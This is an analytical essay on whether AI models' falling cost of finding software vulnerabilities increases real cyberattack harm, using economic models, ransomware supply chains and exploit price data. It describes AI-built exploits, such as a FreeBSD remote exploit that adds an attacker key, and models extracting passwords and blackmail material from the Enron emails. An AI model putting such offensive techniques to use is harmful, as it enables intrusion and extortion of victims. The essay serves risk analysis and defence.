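# When does cheaper discovery of harmful capabilities increase realized harm?

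## From finding a flaw to causing a loss

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files, crash the machine or take control of it. Until recently, only a few specialists could find serious vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also warned that such abilities would soon spread and could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive.

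Attackers, though, use very few of the vulnerabilities that are disclosed. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities newly listed as having evidence of real attacks in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data. In *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, three colleagues, Baines, Condon and Black (2026), put the share for 2025 at barely 1% of more than 48,000 new entries. Root Evidence (2026), another security company, also arrived at 1.4%. So far, attackers have used a similarly small share of the flaws found by AI tools. Garrity's ratio compares the flaws newly listed as attacked with those published in the same months, and these are not always the same flaws. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so some of those published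 in 2026 will be used in attacks later.

So it is unclear how much a collapse in the cost of finding flaws (the discovery cost) would change realized harm, meaning the losses that victims actually suffer. A larger supply of flaws might change little if attackers already ignore 99% of the known ones, or a great deal if the new ones are of a kind that attackers wanted and could not get. Several steps also separate finding a flaw from causing a loss. The same question arises for fraud and for chemical and biological weapons, but software is easier to study because it has a public, numbered list of flaws and several organisations track which ones attackers use.

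### Basic terms

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* to include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code. A help desk that resets passwords for anyone who asks would qualify. The counts above, however, cover only flaws in products.

An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Researchers write proofs of concept, which show that a flaw could be exploited, and send them to the software's maker as evidence.

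A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, or an exploit for one. Once the maker publishes a fix, the vulnerability becomes an n-day, which is publicly known but still present on every machine that hasn't been updated. Counts of zero-days vary enormously because definitions vary. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, applies the term to any flaw that nobody knew about, and by that definition Anthropic has thousands. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's count, includes only vulnerabilities that attackers used before a fix was public, and Google found 90 of those in 2025.

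The US government sponsors the public list of flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each record contains an identifying number, a brief description and references, but not the flaw's risk or how to fix it. A flaw that its finder keeps secret does not appear on the list.

A known exploited vulnerability is a published one for which there is evidence of use in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the official catalogue and explains its rules in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An attempted exploit counts even if it fails because the target is a decoy or doesn't have the flaw. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept don't count. Private lists include more flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws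 on its list against vulnerable machines that it runs as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, divides such an attack into functions that different criminals perform and sell to one another.

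The first step is finding a flaw, which criminals seldom do themselves. According to the NCSC and NCA, ransomware gangs have little need to develop zero-days, because the work is expensive and plenty of machines are never updated. Criminals can wait for the maker to publish a fix and work backwards from it to the flaw. This fits Google's figures, in which Charrier and colleagues linked only nine of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to financially motivated groups. Expert attention has been the scarce resource at this step. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) adopts the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe only because the few people able to break it had more rewarding things to look at.

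An exploit developer then has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which can be difficult. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a file server copy up to 400 bytes from a stranger's message into a space with room for 96. Taking control of the server required more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, and only 200 would fit, so the model split them across six messages, the last of which added the attacker's key to the list of people who may log in as administrator. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the same model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because other layers of defence blocked it. This work takes scarce skill and patience, but only the first person to do it needs them, because others can copy the code. The NCSC and NCA say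 that in most cases an exploit is widely available on criminal forums less than a week after the fix comes out.

An attacker with an exploit needs machines to use it on. Specialists called access brokers scan the internet, break in wherever they can, and sell the footholds, known as initial access. Few pick a victim in advance. Most gather access in bulk, then sort through it for businesses that look likely to pay. Scanning is easy, so brokers are limited by the number of worthwhile organisations that still run the vulnerable version. Some organisations remain vulnerable long after a fix is available. In one count, about a tenth of Exchange mail servers, some 700 machines, mostly in businesses, still lacked a fix months after Microsoft published it in February 2023.

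The buyer of the foothold is often an affiliate, a criminal who uses ransomware that another group wrote and offers as a service. The affiliate has to get from the first machine to the systems the business cannot run without, copy the valuable data, and lock the rest before anyone notices. This takes hours of skilled work on an unfamiliar network. AI may make this work easier too. In an independent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks. Sistany points out, however, that the networks were poorly defended and that the model was not penalized for conspicuous activity, which is how intruders get caught in a real company.

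The next step is monetization, in which the attacker turns access or stolen data into money they can keep and spend. Few victims pay, and safe ways to cash out are also scarce. Victims who do pay usually use cryptocurrency. According to The Record's summary of the British paper, the attack path ends only when that cryptocurrency is converted into cash. Launderers handle the conversion. Europol, the EU's police agency, describes them using privacy-focused coins and offshore exchanges, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*.

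Everyone in the chain also has to stay out of prison, and many do so by living where foreign police can't reach them. The major threat to Britain comes from Russian-speaking criminals, whom the National Crime Agency concedes it can rarely bring to court. Police instead go after the services these criminals share. In 2023 American, German and British agencies shut down Hive, a ransomware service that had extorted more than $100 million over two years.

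Because of this division of labour, a newcomer with a good flaw and no other skills can buy the remaining steps and go on to cause losses. But if affiliates are already busy, or too few victims pay, extra flaws go unused. Discovery is only sometimes what economists call the binding constraint, the step whose scarcity limits the total. It was in 2025, when extortionists using the Cl0p name exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that large companies use to run their operations. Charrier and colleagues date the exploitation to 9 August at the latest, weeks before Oracle had a fix, so updating promptly would not have protected the victims. In late September executives at numerous organisations, all exposed by that one flaw, received demands by email.

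### How far the cost of finding has fallen

Carlini and colleagues used a simple method to get the Mythos Preview results. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and reported what they found. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports.

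A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, the worst of which was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so the total is a better measure of what a search costs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000. Building an exploit also became cheaper. The model took half a day and less than $1,000 to turn a published report of a Linux flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

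These are the developer's own figures, for a model that few people could use. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The project included up to $100 million in usage credits so that participants could search their own code. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, which also cover newer models. Because access was restricted, Sistany reads the April results as proof that the capability exists, but not as evidence of the price at which an ordinary buyer could get it.

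*The falling cost of a hack*, from Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, tracks that price over time. It describes a trial of seven generally available models on one critical zero-day in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. By Xint's dating, public models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but could find it for $43 in July and for $4 in September, when the search took 13 minutes. A tenfold drop in two months is startling, but it concerns a single flaw, which Xint chose and already knew was there. The $4 is therefore closer in kind to Anthropic's $50 than to its $20,000. Both companies also benefit if their products seem powerful. It would still be hard to attribute the direction of the change to that incentive, because one generation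 of public models failed to find the flaw and the next found it.

An academic model helps with reading such numbers. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper by a University College London researcher and two co-authors from industry, separate a candidate report (a model's suspicion that something is wrong) from a confirmed vulnerability, and both of these from a working chain of exploits. Someone has to check the candidates, and that labour belongs in the price:

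cost per confirmed flaw = (G + N × h × w) ÷ (N × p)

G is the cost of running the model, N the number of candidate reports, h the hours a person spends checking each one, w that person's hourly cost, and p the share of candidates that are real. If G is $20,000, roughly the OpenBSD bill, and we assume for illustration that there are 100 candidates, that each takes two hours to check at $100 an hour, and that half are real, then each confirmed flaw costs $800. If the model were free, each confirmed flaw would still cost $400 in checking.

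How much this matters depends on the type of flaw. For errors in how a program handles memory, an automatic tool can confirm a crash, so h is close to zero and nearly all of the saving remains. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such near-perfect check for flaws of logic, such as a login page that can be made to skip the password check. Even so, contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Discovery has become much cheaper on any of these measures, though by less than the price of a lucky run suggests.

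### More flaws, more possible attacks, more harm

Arguments about AI and hacking often conflate the claims that people now find more flaws, that attackers could now carry out attacks that were beyond them before, and that victims lose more. The first is the best supported. There is good evidence for part of the second, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. However, they had access to a restricted model and didn't need to find a victim, move through a network or collect a ransom. The third claim needs separate evidence because it doesn't follow from the other two.

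Both sides of the 2026 debate have skipped steps in their reasoning. Anthropic cited the flaws the model had found to warn of more frequent and more destructive attacks, but didn't discuss what else limits attackers. Garrity concluded from the small number of AI-found flaws in use that the danger had been overhyped, while acknowledging that it was early. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that one attacker tried once on a decoy counts the same as one used to steal the files of a thousand companies.

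Cheaper discovery has caused harm if losses are higher than they would have been over the same period had discovery stayed expensive. Uplift is defined by the same kind of comparison, as the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over the tools they would otherwise have used. Some attacks that begin with an AI-found flaw would have happened anyway, because someone else would have found the same flaw (rediscovery) or because the attacker had another way in. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers switch readily between known flaws, stolen passwords and deception, depending on which is cheapest.

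The comparison should also include the attacks that defenders prevent. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can exploit it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier treats finding, exploiting and patching flaws as separate abilities that may improve at different speeds. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software that is hard to patch.

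Suppose a gang has the staff to handle fifty victims a year and switches from stolen passwords to a flaw that an AI model found. Investigators would trace fifty attacks to the flaw, but if the victims were much like the previous year's, the flaw would have added no harm. If the flaw instead let the gang into larger companies that it had never breached with stolen passwords, losses would rise even though the number of attacks stayed at fifty.

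## How attack numbers respond to a cheaper input

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gave economists their standard account of crime. In this account, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals face different costs and benefits from other people, but need not have unusual motives. Becker wrote the number of offences as a function of the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all term for everything else, such as the income available from legal and illegal work. Cheaper discovery belongs in the catch-all term because it raises what an attacker can earn.

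For an attacker who wants money, the condition for going ahead is:

expected gain > discovery cost + operating cost + monetization cost + expected punishment

Operating cost covers building the exploit, breaking in and moving through the network, including the attacker's own time, valued at what it would earn elsewhere. Monetization cost is mostly the launderer's cut. Expected punishment is the chance of conviction multiplied by the sum the attacker would pay to avoid the sentence.

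Multiplying the chance of conviction by the severity of the sentence treats attackers as indifferent to risk, which Becker did not assume. He cited evidence suggesting that offenders respond more to the odds of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his model means they like taking risks. A small chance of a long sentence would deter such people less than the multiplication implies.

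Victims differ in how much they will pay and how hard they are to reach. Attackers start with the most profitable victims and stop when an attack would only just recover its cost. When that cost falls, more victims become worth attacking, and the number of extra attacks depends on how many were just short of profitable. Economists summarise this response with an elasticity, which here is the percentage rise in attacks for each one percent fall in the total cost of an attack. Researchers have estimated similar figures for ordinary crime, but the 1.5 used below is only an illustration.

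### Discovery's share of the total

Discovery's cost share is the part of an attack's total cost that goes on finding the flaw. If the share is 20% and discovery becomes 1% cheaper, the whole attack becomes 0.2% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, attacks then rise by 0.3%. In general:

response of attacks to discovery cost = discovery's cost share × elasticity of attacks to total cost

The rule is exact only for small changes, because discovery's share of the total cost shrinks as discovery gets cheaper. For a large fall in the cost of discovery, it is safer to work out the new total cost first and apply the elasticity to that. Suppose discovery becomes 90% cheaper and nothing else changes. If discovery was 2% of the total, an attack now costs 98.2% of what it did, and the number of attacks is multiplied by 0.982 to the power −1.5, or about 1.03. If discovery was 60% of the total, an attack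 now costs 46% of what it did, and the number of attacks is multiplied by about 3.2.

These figures assume that attackers can turn any number of successful attacks into money. In practice they need launderers, and money mules who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts. If these people can handle only so many attacks a year, a profit-seeking gang gains nothing by exceeding that number. The table starts from 100 attacks a year and applies the 90% fall.

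| Discovery's share of cost before the fall | Total cost after the fall | Attacks with no cap | Attacks if cash-out capacity is 150 | Attacks if cash-out capacity is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.2% | 103 | 103 | 100 |
| 60% | 46% | 320 | 150 | 100 |

If attackers are already at the cap on attack numbers, neither fall in cost leads to more attacks. Losses could still rise, because a gang with more flaws to choose from may pick richer victims.

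Each further price cut has less effect. In the 60% case, a second 90% fall, which leaves discovery at a hundredth of its original cost, raises attacks from 3.2 to 3.9 times the starting number. Making discovery free would add almost nothing more. Xint reported a drop from $43 to $4 for one Chrome flaw. That is tenfold, but the $39 saved is negligible for a gang that spends thousands of dollars on each victim.

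Expected punishment is part of an attack's total cost, so the same 90% fall in the cost of discovery can affect two attackers very differently. Suppose each spends $600 on discovery and $400 on everything else. One lives where the police can't reach and ignores the risk of prison, so discovery is 60% of the total and attacks rise 3.2-fold. The other faces an expected punishment equivalent to $9,000, so discovery is only 6% of the total and attacks rise by about 9%. Cheaper discovery should therefore increase attacks most where law enforcement is weakest.

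### When attackers can switch inputs, and when they can't

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall worked out a related set of rules for what he called derived demand. Builders, for example, want plasterers only because people want houses. Attackers' demand for software flaws is derived in the same sense.

Producers respond strongly to a change in an input's price when their customers care about the price of the final product, when they can easily swap other inputs for this one, and when suppliers of the other inputs can provide more without charging much more. The response is also stronger when the input makes up a large share of total cost, but John Hicks showed that this holds only if customers can give up the product more easily than producers can swap inputs.

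Swapping is the condition that most needs care, because it affects the use of flaws much more than the number of attacks. Pesoli and colleagues' point that attackers move between flaws, stolen passwords and deception is an instance of it. Economists measure the ease of swapping with an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the mix of two inputs for each one percent change in their relative price. If the other inputs are plentiful, the standard formula for the use of an input is:

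response of flaw use = (s × ε) + ((1 − s) × σ)

Here s is discovery's cost share, ε is the elasticity of attacks to total cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If s is 2%, ε is 1.5 and, for illustration, σ is 2, then making discovery 1% cheaper leads attackers to use about 2% more flaws but launch only 0.03% more attacks. Nearly all of the extra flaws replace other means of entry, so a sharp rise in exploited flaws is weak evidence of a rise in attacks.

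The 3% rise in the table assumes that attackers keep using every input in the same proportions. If they can shift towards the input that has become cheap, they save more. With a substitution elasticity of 2, the same 90% fall lowers the total cost of an attack by about 15%, and attacks rise by 28%. A small cost share therefore keeps the rise in attacks small only if attackers can't use flaws in place of the other things they spend money on. They can use flaws instead of purchased passwords, but they would still need to launder ransoms.

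Attackers need laundering as well as a flaw to exploit, so laundering is a complement to discovery. When discovery gets cheaper but a complement is scarce, the complement's price rises and absorbs the saving. Suppose the least profitable attack still worth doing brings in $10,000 and costs $6,000 for discovery, $2,000 for laundering and $2,000 for everything else. If discovery falls to $600 and other prices stay the same, each attack leaves $5,400, so gangs try to carry out more. If launderers have no spare capacity, the gangs bid up the laundering fee until it reaches $7,400. The number of attacks stays the same, and the launderers collect the entire saving.

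Between unlimited capacity and none at all, part of the saving survives. Let t be laundering's share of the cost and e the elasticity of its supply, the percentage increase in laundering on offer for each one percent rise in the fee. If every attack needs the same amount of laundering, then:

response of attacks to discovery cost = (s × ε) ÷ (1 + (t × ε ÷ e))

If discovery makes up 60% of the cost, laundering makes up 30% and ε is 1.5, the response is 0.9 when laundering is plentiful. It falls to 0.47 if the supply elasticity of laundering is 0.5, meaning that doubling the fee brings out only modestly more laundering. If the supply elasticity is zero, the response is also zero, which is the cap in the table. But high fees attract new launderers, so a shortage that absorbs the whole saving this year may absorb less of it in three years.

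### Why obscure software was safe

So far the model has treated discovery as a cost of each attack. In fact an attacker pays it once per flaw and can then use the flaw on everyone who runs the software. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, built a simple model on this fact:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

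Suppose an attacker can reach 200 users of a program, and each is worth $50 after the other costs of the attack, so the attacker can earn at most $10,000. If finding and exploiting a flaw costs $30,000, the attacker would lose $20,000 and leaves the program alone. If it costs $300, the attacker makes $9,700. The attack becomes profitable only when the cost drops below $10,000. A fall from $30,000 to $11,000 would therefore make no difference to these 200 people, and a further fall from $300 to $30 would make hardly any.

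Carlini, Nasr and colleagues write that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes reverse engineering, exploit construction and testing as costs that hardly depend on the number of users. Attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used systems, even though these are the best defended.

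The cost share in the earlier rule therefore varies by program, and both rows of the table could apply to the same gang at the same time if it were considering two targets. Suppose the rest of an attack costs $50 per victim. A $1 million flaw in a program with a million reachable users adds $1 per victim, or 2% of the total. For the program with 200 users, a $30,000 flaw adds $150 per victim, or 75% of the total.

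How much this adds to total losses depends on how many neglected programs there are and how many people use them. At $50 a victim, an attacker needs 600 victims to recover the cost of a $30,000 flaw, but only six for a $300 flaw. Program sizes might follow a common pattern in which ten times as many programs have at least 60 reachable users as have at least 600, with the same ratio at other sizes. If so, and if the biggest program has six million reachable users, the fall from $30,000 to $300 multiplies the number of programs worth attacking by a hundred. The number of reachable victims rises by only about half, because the newly attractive programs are tiny. If real software is anything like this, a count of attacked programs would greatly exaggerate the added harm. The change would still be grim for the people who use those programs, many of whom have never had to think about a targeted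 attack.

Another reason attackers ignored such software is that experts were scarce, an argument Sistany adopts from Chlipala. Experts might not look for a flaw even if it was worth more than it cost to find. If a week's work on an obscure program would earn an expert $10,000, and a week on a browser $50,000, the expert works on the browser. This is Becker's condition again, with time valued at its best alternative use. Automation removes the need to choose because an attacker can run one copy of a model on the browser and another on the obscure program.

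*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by someone who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, says that top exploit developers learned the internals of font-rendering code because it helped them break into browsers. Meanwhile, important parts of less glamorous products had "never even seen a fuzzer", a basic tool that feeds a program malformed input until something breaks. Criminals could have made good money by attacking routers and printers in regional banks and hospitals, but the most skilled people could earn more from Chrome. The essay argues that every company's IT department relied on this neglect when assessing risk, and that attackers will now target everything. Some of these devices are harder to patch than Chrome, which updates itself, because someone has to drive to the site and press a button.

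The essay also reports an objection from a friend at a large vendor, who expects layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even when flaws are easy to find. This objection is stronger for browsers and operating systems than for a printer without those layers.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which systems to examine, and finds that criminals are more likely to compromise the systems that are harder to examine. Only people who expect a large reward examine those systems, and criminals usually expect more from a flaw than researchers who report it. This theoretical result seems to contradict Chlipala, but it assumes enough hackers for nearly every system to attract some. With an average of five per system, the chance that nobody looks is below 0.7%. Chlipala is describing software that nobody examined, and that lack of attention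 did protect its users. Once easier discovery leads people to examine such software, Park and Park's question about who looks first becomes important.

Competition with defenders also produces a threshold. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender first invests in finding and repairing flaws, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker's incentive, θ, is the value of a successful attack times search productivity, divided by search cost. The defender's strength, B, is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws times the rate of repair. The attacker doesn't search if B is at least as large as θ. Otherwise, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(B ÷ θ).

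A 90% fall in the attacker's search cost multiplies θ by ten, and the effect depends on where θ starts. With B held at 1, an attacker still doesn't attack if θ rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If θ rises from 0.5 to 5, the chance of a compromise goes from zero to 55%. If it rises from 4 to 40, the chance goes from 50% to 84%. No single elasticity describes all three cases. An analyst who measured the response among well-defended systems before θ reached the threshold would conclude that cheaper discovery was harmless, and could be badly wrong about the next fall in cost.

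Some cost reductions don't work through a threshold of this kind. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* examines the costs that recur with each target. Most people an attacker approaches yield nothing, so approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of worthwhile victims exceeds C ÷ (G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the net gain from a success. If one person in a hundred is worth attacking, a success has to net more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. The formula leaves out the cost of finding the flaw because, once an attacker has paid it, it no longer affects how many people to target.

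When the cost per attempt falls, attackers also attack less promising targets, and many of the extra attempts fail. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker can rank people fairly well by how likely they are to be worth attacking. If C fell a hundredfold relative to G, this attacker would go from reaching about 5% of the worthwhile victims to about 82%, or roughly 16 times as many. On the same curve, fruitless attempts would rise more than 600-fold. Measuring harm by the number of attempts would therefore greatly overstate the increase.

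### Coal and the rebound effect

Commentators often invoke the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines and furnaces would not conserve Britain's coal. Efficiency made coal-powered work cheaper, so people found more uses for it. Scotland's iron industry cut the coal it needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but its total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

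Energy researchers now call this response rebound, the rise in use that offsets part or all of the saving. Suppose a new engine halves the fuel a car needs per mile, and fuel is the only cost of driving, so the cost per mile also halves. If the elasticity of driving to its cost is 0.3, people drive 23% more, and total fuel use falls by 38% instead of 50%, which means about a quarter of the expected saving is lost. At an elasticity of one, the extra driving uses up the whole saving. Above one, total fuel use rises. Researchers call this backfire, and it is what Jevons described.

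Modern estimates for households are mostly well below that. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre put the direct rebound for heating and car travel in rich countries below 30%. Effects across a whole economy are probably larger but much harder to measure, because cheap energy also lowers the price of other goods and leaves people with money to spend on them. Jevons's ironmasters had a large market to expand into, whereas a family that has insulated its house usually wants only a limited amount of extra warmth.

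These findings suggest that rebound in energy use is usually modest, but a similarly modest rise in cyberattacks would not reduce the total damage. Fuel use equals miles driven multiplied by fuel per mile, so it can fall even as miles rise, because each mile takes less fuel. Damage from cyberattacks depends on the number of attacks, which corresponds to miles, and an attack does no less harm to its victims because it took fewer hours of expert work.

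So an elasticity well below one, which would be good news for fuel, still means more harm here. Take the earlier case in which discovery is 60% of the cost and becomes 90% cheaper, but let the elasticity be 0.3 instead of 1.5. Attackers' total spending falls by 42%, but the number of attacks rises by 26%. Any elasticity above zero increases the number of attacks, and a higher elasticity makes the increase larger.

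*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a worked example of how losses depend on the number of attacks. Ten ransomware groups each launch 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes an average loss of $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. If the extra attacks succeed as often and cause the same average loss, the 3% rise in the table adds about $3 million a year, and the 3.2-fold rise brings the total to nearly $330 million.

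The extra attacks may differ from the existing ones in how much harm they do and how much they earn. Becker thought it plausible that each additional offence does more harm than the last. If attackers work down the list of victims described above, starting with the most profitable, each additional attack earns them less. But harm is only loosely connected to income. In the ransomware example, a successful attack is assumed to earn the criminals $165,000 and cost the victim almost five times as much. A barely profitable attack can still ruin a small company.

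The analogy with coal fails in other respects. Every ton of iron needs its own coal, but once someone has found a flaw, any number of attackers can use it. Discovery is therefore a smaller part of the cost of each attack, and a single cheap find can matter far more than a single cheap ton of coal. The more widely criminals use a flaw, the sooner somebody notices and repairs it, whereas heavy use of a coal seam doesn't lead anyone to disable it. Jevons's ironmasters also had no opponents who benefited from cheaper coal. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so harm could fall as discovery gets cheaper. Rebound calculations don't allow for that because they include only the people who want more of the cheaper input.

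### When the kind of attack changes

An elasticity describes how people respond to a change in cost while doing roughly what they did before. Discovery costs have fallen tenfold or more, and a drop that large may lead attackers to do something entirely different.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues make this case by distinguishing an attack's breadth from its depth. An attacker could target millions of people with one generic method, such as ordinary ransomware, or spend months on a single bank. Combining the two was too expensive because people had to adapt the attack to each victim, so most people could reasonably assume that nobody would study their private life to rob them. A model can adapt attacks at scale by going through each victim's messages and photographs.

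To test the idea, the researchers gave language models half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of their answers were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its answers were correct. The models also found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair, which the scanner was not designed to recognise. In May 2025 the models cost between $60 and $100 to run, against $1.50 for the scanner, but the researchers expected falling prices to remove this disadvantage. They also thought that models could not yet find flaws in the best-protected systems, but Mythos Preview did so within a year.

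Tailored attacks of this sort raise the attacker's income, which the cost-share rule leaves out. In the earlier example of a program with 200 reachable users, if reading each victim's files raises the profit per victim from $50 to $500, the users are worth $100,000 together, and the program becomes a target even at the old discovery cost of $30,000. An analyst who tracked only the cost of finding flaws would miss this. Zhuo and colleagues call the combination of breadth and depth a qualitative shift, and add that attackers can tolerate frequent failure as long as each attempt is cheap.

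In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda argues that when an attempt costs $20, an attacker no longer needs to choose targets carefully and can buy more attempts instead. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts cost $20,000 and have a 63% chance of at least one success. He acknowledges that real attempts aren't independent, because one AI agent can leave notes for the next. But an attack is a chain of steps, and more attempts help only if the model has some chance of completing every step.

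AI may also lower several costs at the same time. zkSecurity, a security company, argues that a model can change the economics of attacks by making each stage cheaper, from learning an unfamiliar codebase to trying again after a failure, even if it can't carry out whole attacks on its own. If every component of cost fell by 90%, an elasticity of 1.5 would imply a 32-fold rise in attacks, regardless of discovery's original share of the cost. If expected punishment made up a tenth of the original cost and did not change, the rise would be about 12-fold. Both figures apply the elasticity so far outside ordinary experience that they are better treated as a warning about the method than as forecasts.

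These objections are strong reasons not to predict harm by multiplying one elasticity by one cost share, but they weaken the underlying logic less. A new kind of attack still has to bring in more than it costs, and if it needs a launderer who has no spare capacity, that shortage stops its growth as it did for the old kind. Blackmailers who demand cryptocurrency from 200 people have 200 payments to collect and hide, while a gang extorting one company has only one. The most worrying changes are those that raise income or avoid the scarce step, for instance by letting an attacker use stolen information directly instead of selling it back to its owner.

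## What exploit prices reveal about scarcity

When discovery gets cheaper and laundering stays scarce, the laundering fee rises, as in the earlier example. Prices can therefore help show which step limits attackers. A high price means buyers want something few people can supply. If attackers can cheaply buy a good they need, a shortage of that good isn't limiting them.

Changes in price are harder to interpret because both supply and demand affect them, but the number of sales usually helps. If the price falls, supply has probably grown if sales rise, and demand has probably dropped if sales fall too. But exploit sellers don't publish sales records. Most published prices are only what a broker offers to pay or what a criminal asks for in an advertisement, and many come from companies that sell protection against attacks.

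People also use "the price of a bug" to mean the price of several different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes the flaw itself, a technique that makes one flaw useful, a chain of exploits that gives full control of a device, and access to a particular victim. Pesoli and colleagues add that an exploit's price depends not only on the cost of producing it but also on what the buyer can do with it, who else has it and what cheaper routes exist. So Xint's $4 search for a Chrome flaw doesn't mean that a working Chrome exploit chain sells for close to $4.

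### Phones, browsers and the price of secrecy

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them to institutional clients, mainly governments. Their highest offers are for "zero-click" chains, which take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected the price lists that were public in early 2026. The most detailed is a 2024 list from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. An older list is from Zerodium, which, according to SecurityWeek, appears to have closed in early 2025. The table compares both lists with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organizer, TrendAI, reports the winning flaws to the manufacturer so they can be fixed.

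| Target | Crowdfense offer | Zerodium's last known offer | Pwn2Own prize, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | $2 million | $250,000 (any phone chain) |
| Android, zero-click chain | $5 million | $2.5 million | $250,000 (any phone chain) |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $85,000–200,000 (any browser) |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million | – |
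| Cisco or Fortinet firewall or router | $100,000 | – | – |
| Home router | $50,000 | – | $3,000–25,000 |

Crowdfense offers at least 20 times the Pwn2Own prize for a phone exploit chain, but only twice the top prize for a home router. TrendAI attributes the gap mainly to secrecy, though contest entries also differ from finished spying tools. A flaw reported to Apple is soon useless for spying. Buyers want a period of covert access, which ForkLog calls a "window of opportunity". They also want the exploit to work every time, because a crash can alert the victim.

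According to Ellis, the former broker Maor Shwartz said publicly in 2019 that exploit buyers paid nothing in advance, a portion after about two weeks of testing, and the rest over three to six months. The seller therefore presumably bore part of the loss if the manufacturer fixed the flaw early. Exploits also need ongoing repair, because software updates can break them even when no one has noticed the flaw. In one of Ellis's examples, a $7 million exploit chain needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year.

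TrendAI considers firewall and router exploits underpriced, given how much access they provide. But a useful good can be cheap if it is plentiful, as water is. If many people can find flaws in firewalls, competition between them will keep the price close to the cost of finding one, however much damage a buyer could do with it. On that reading, the $100,000 offer suggests that a shortage of flaws protects firewalls much less than it protects phones.

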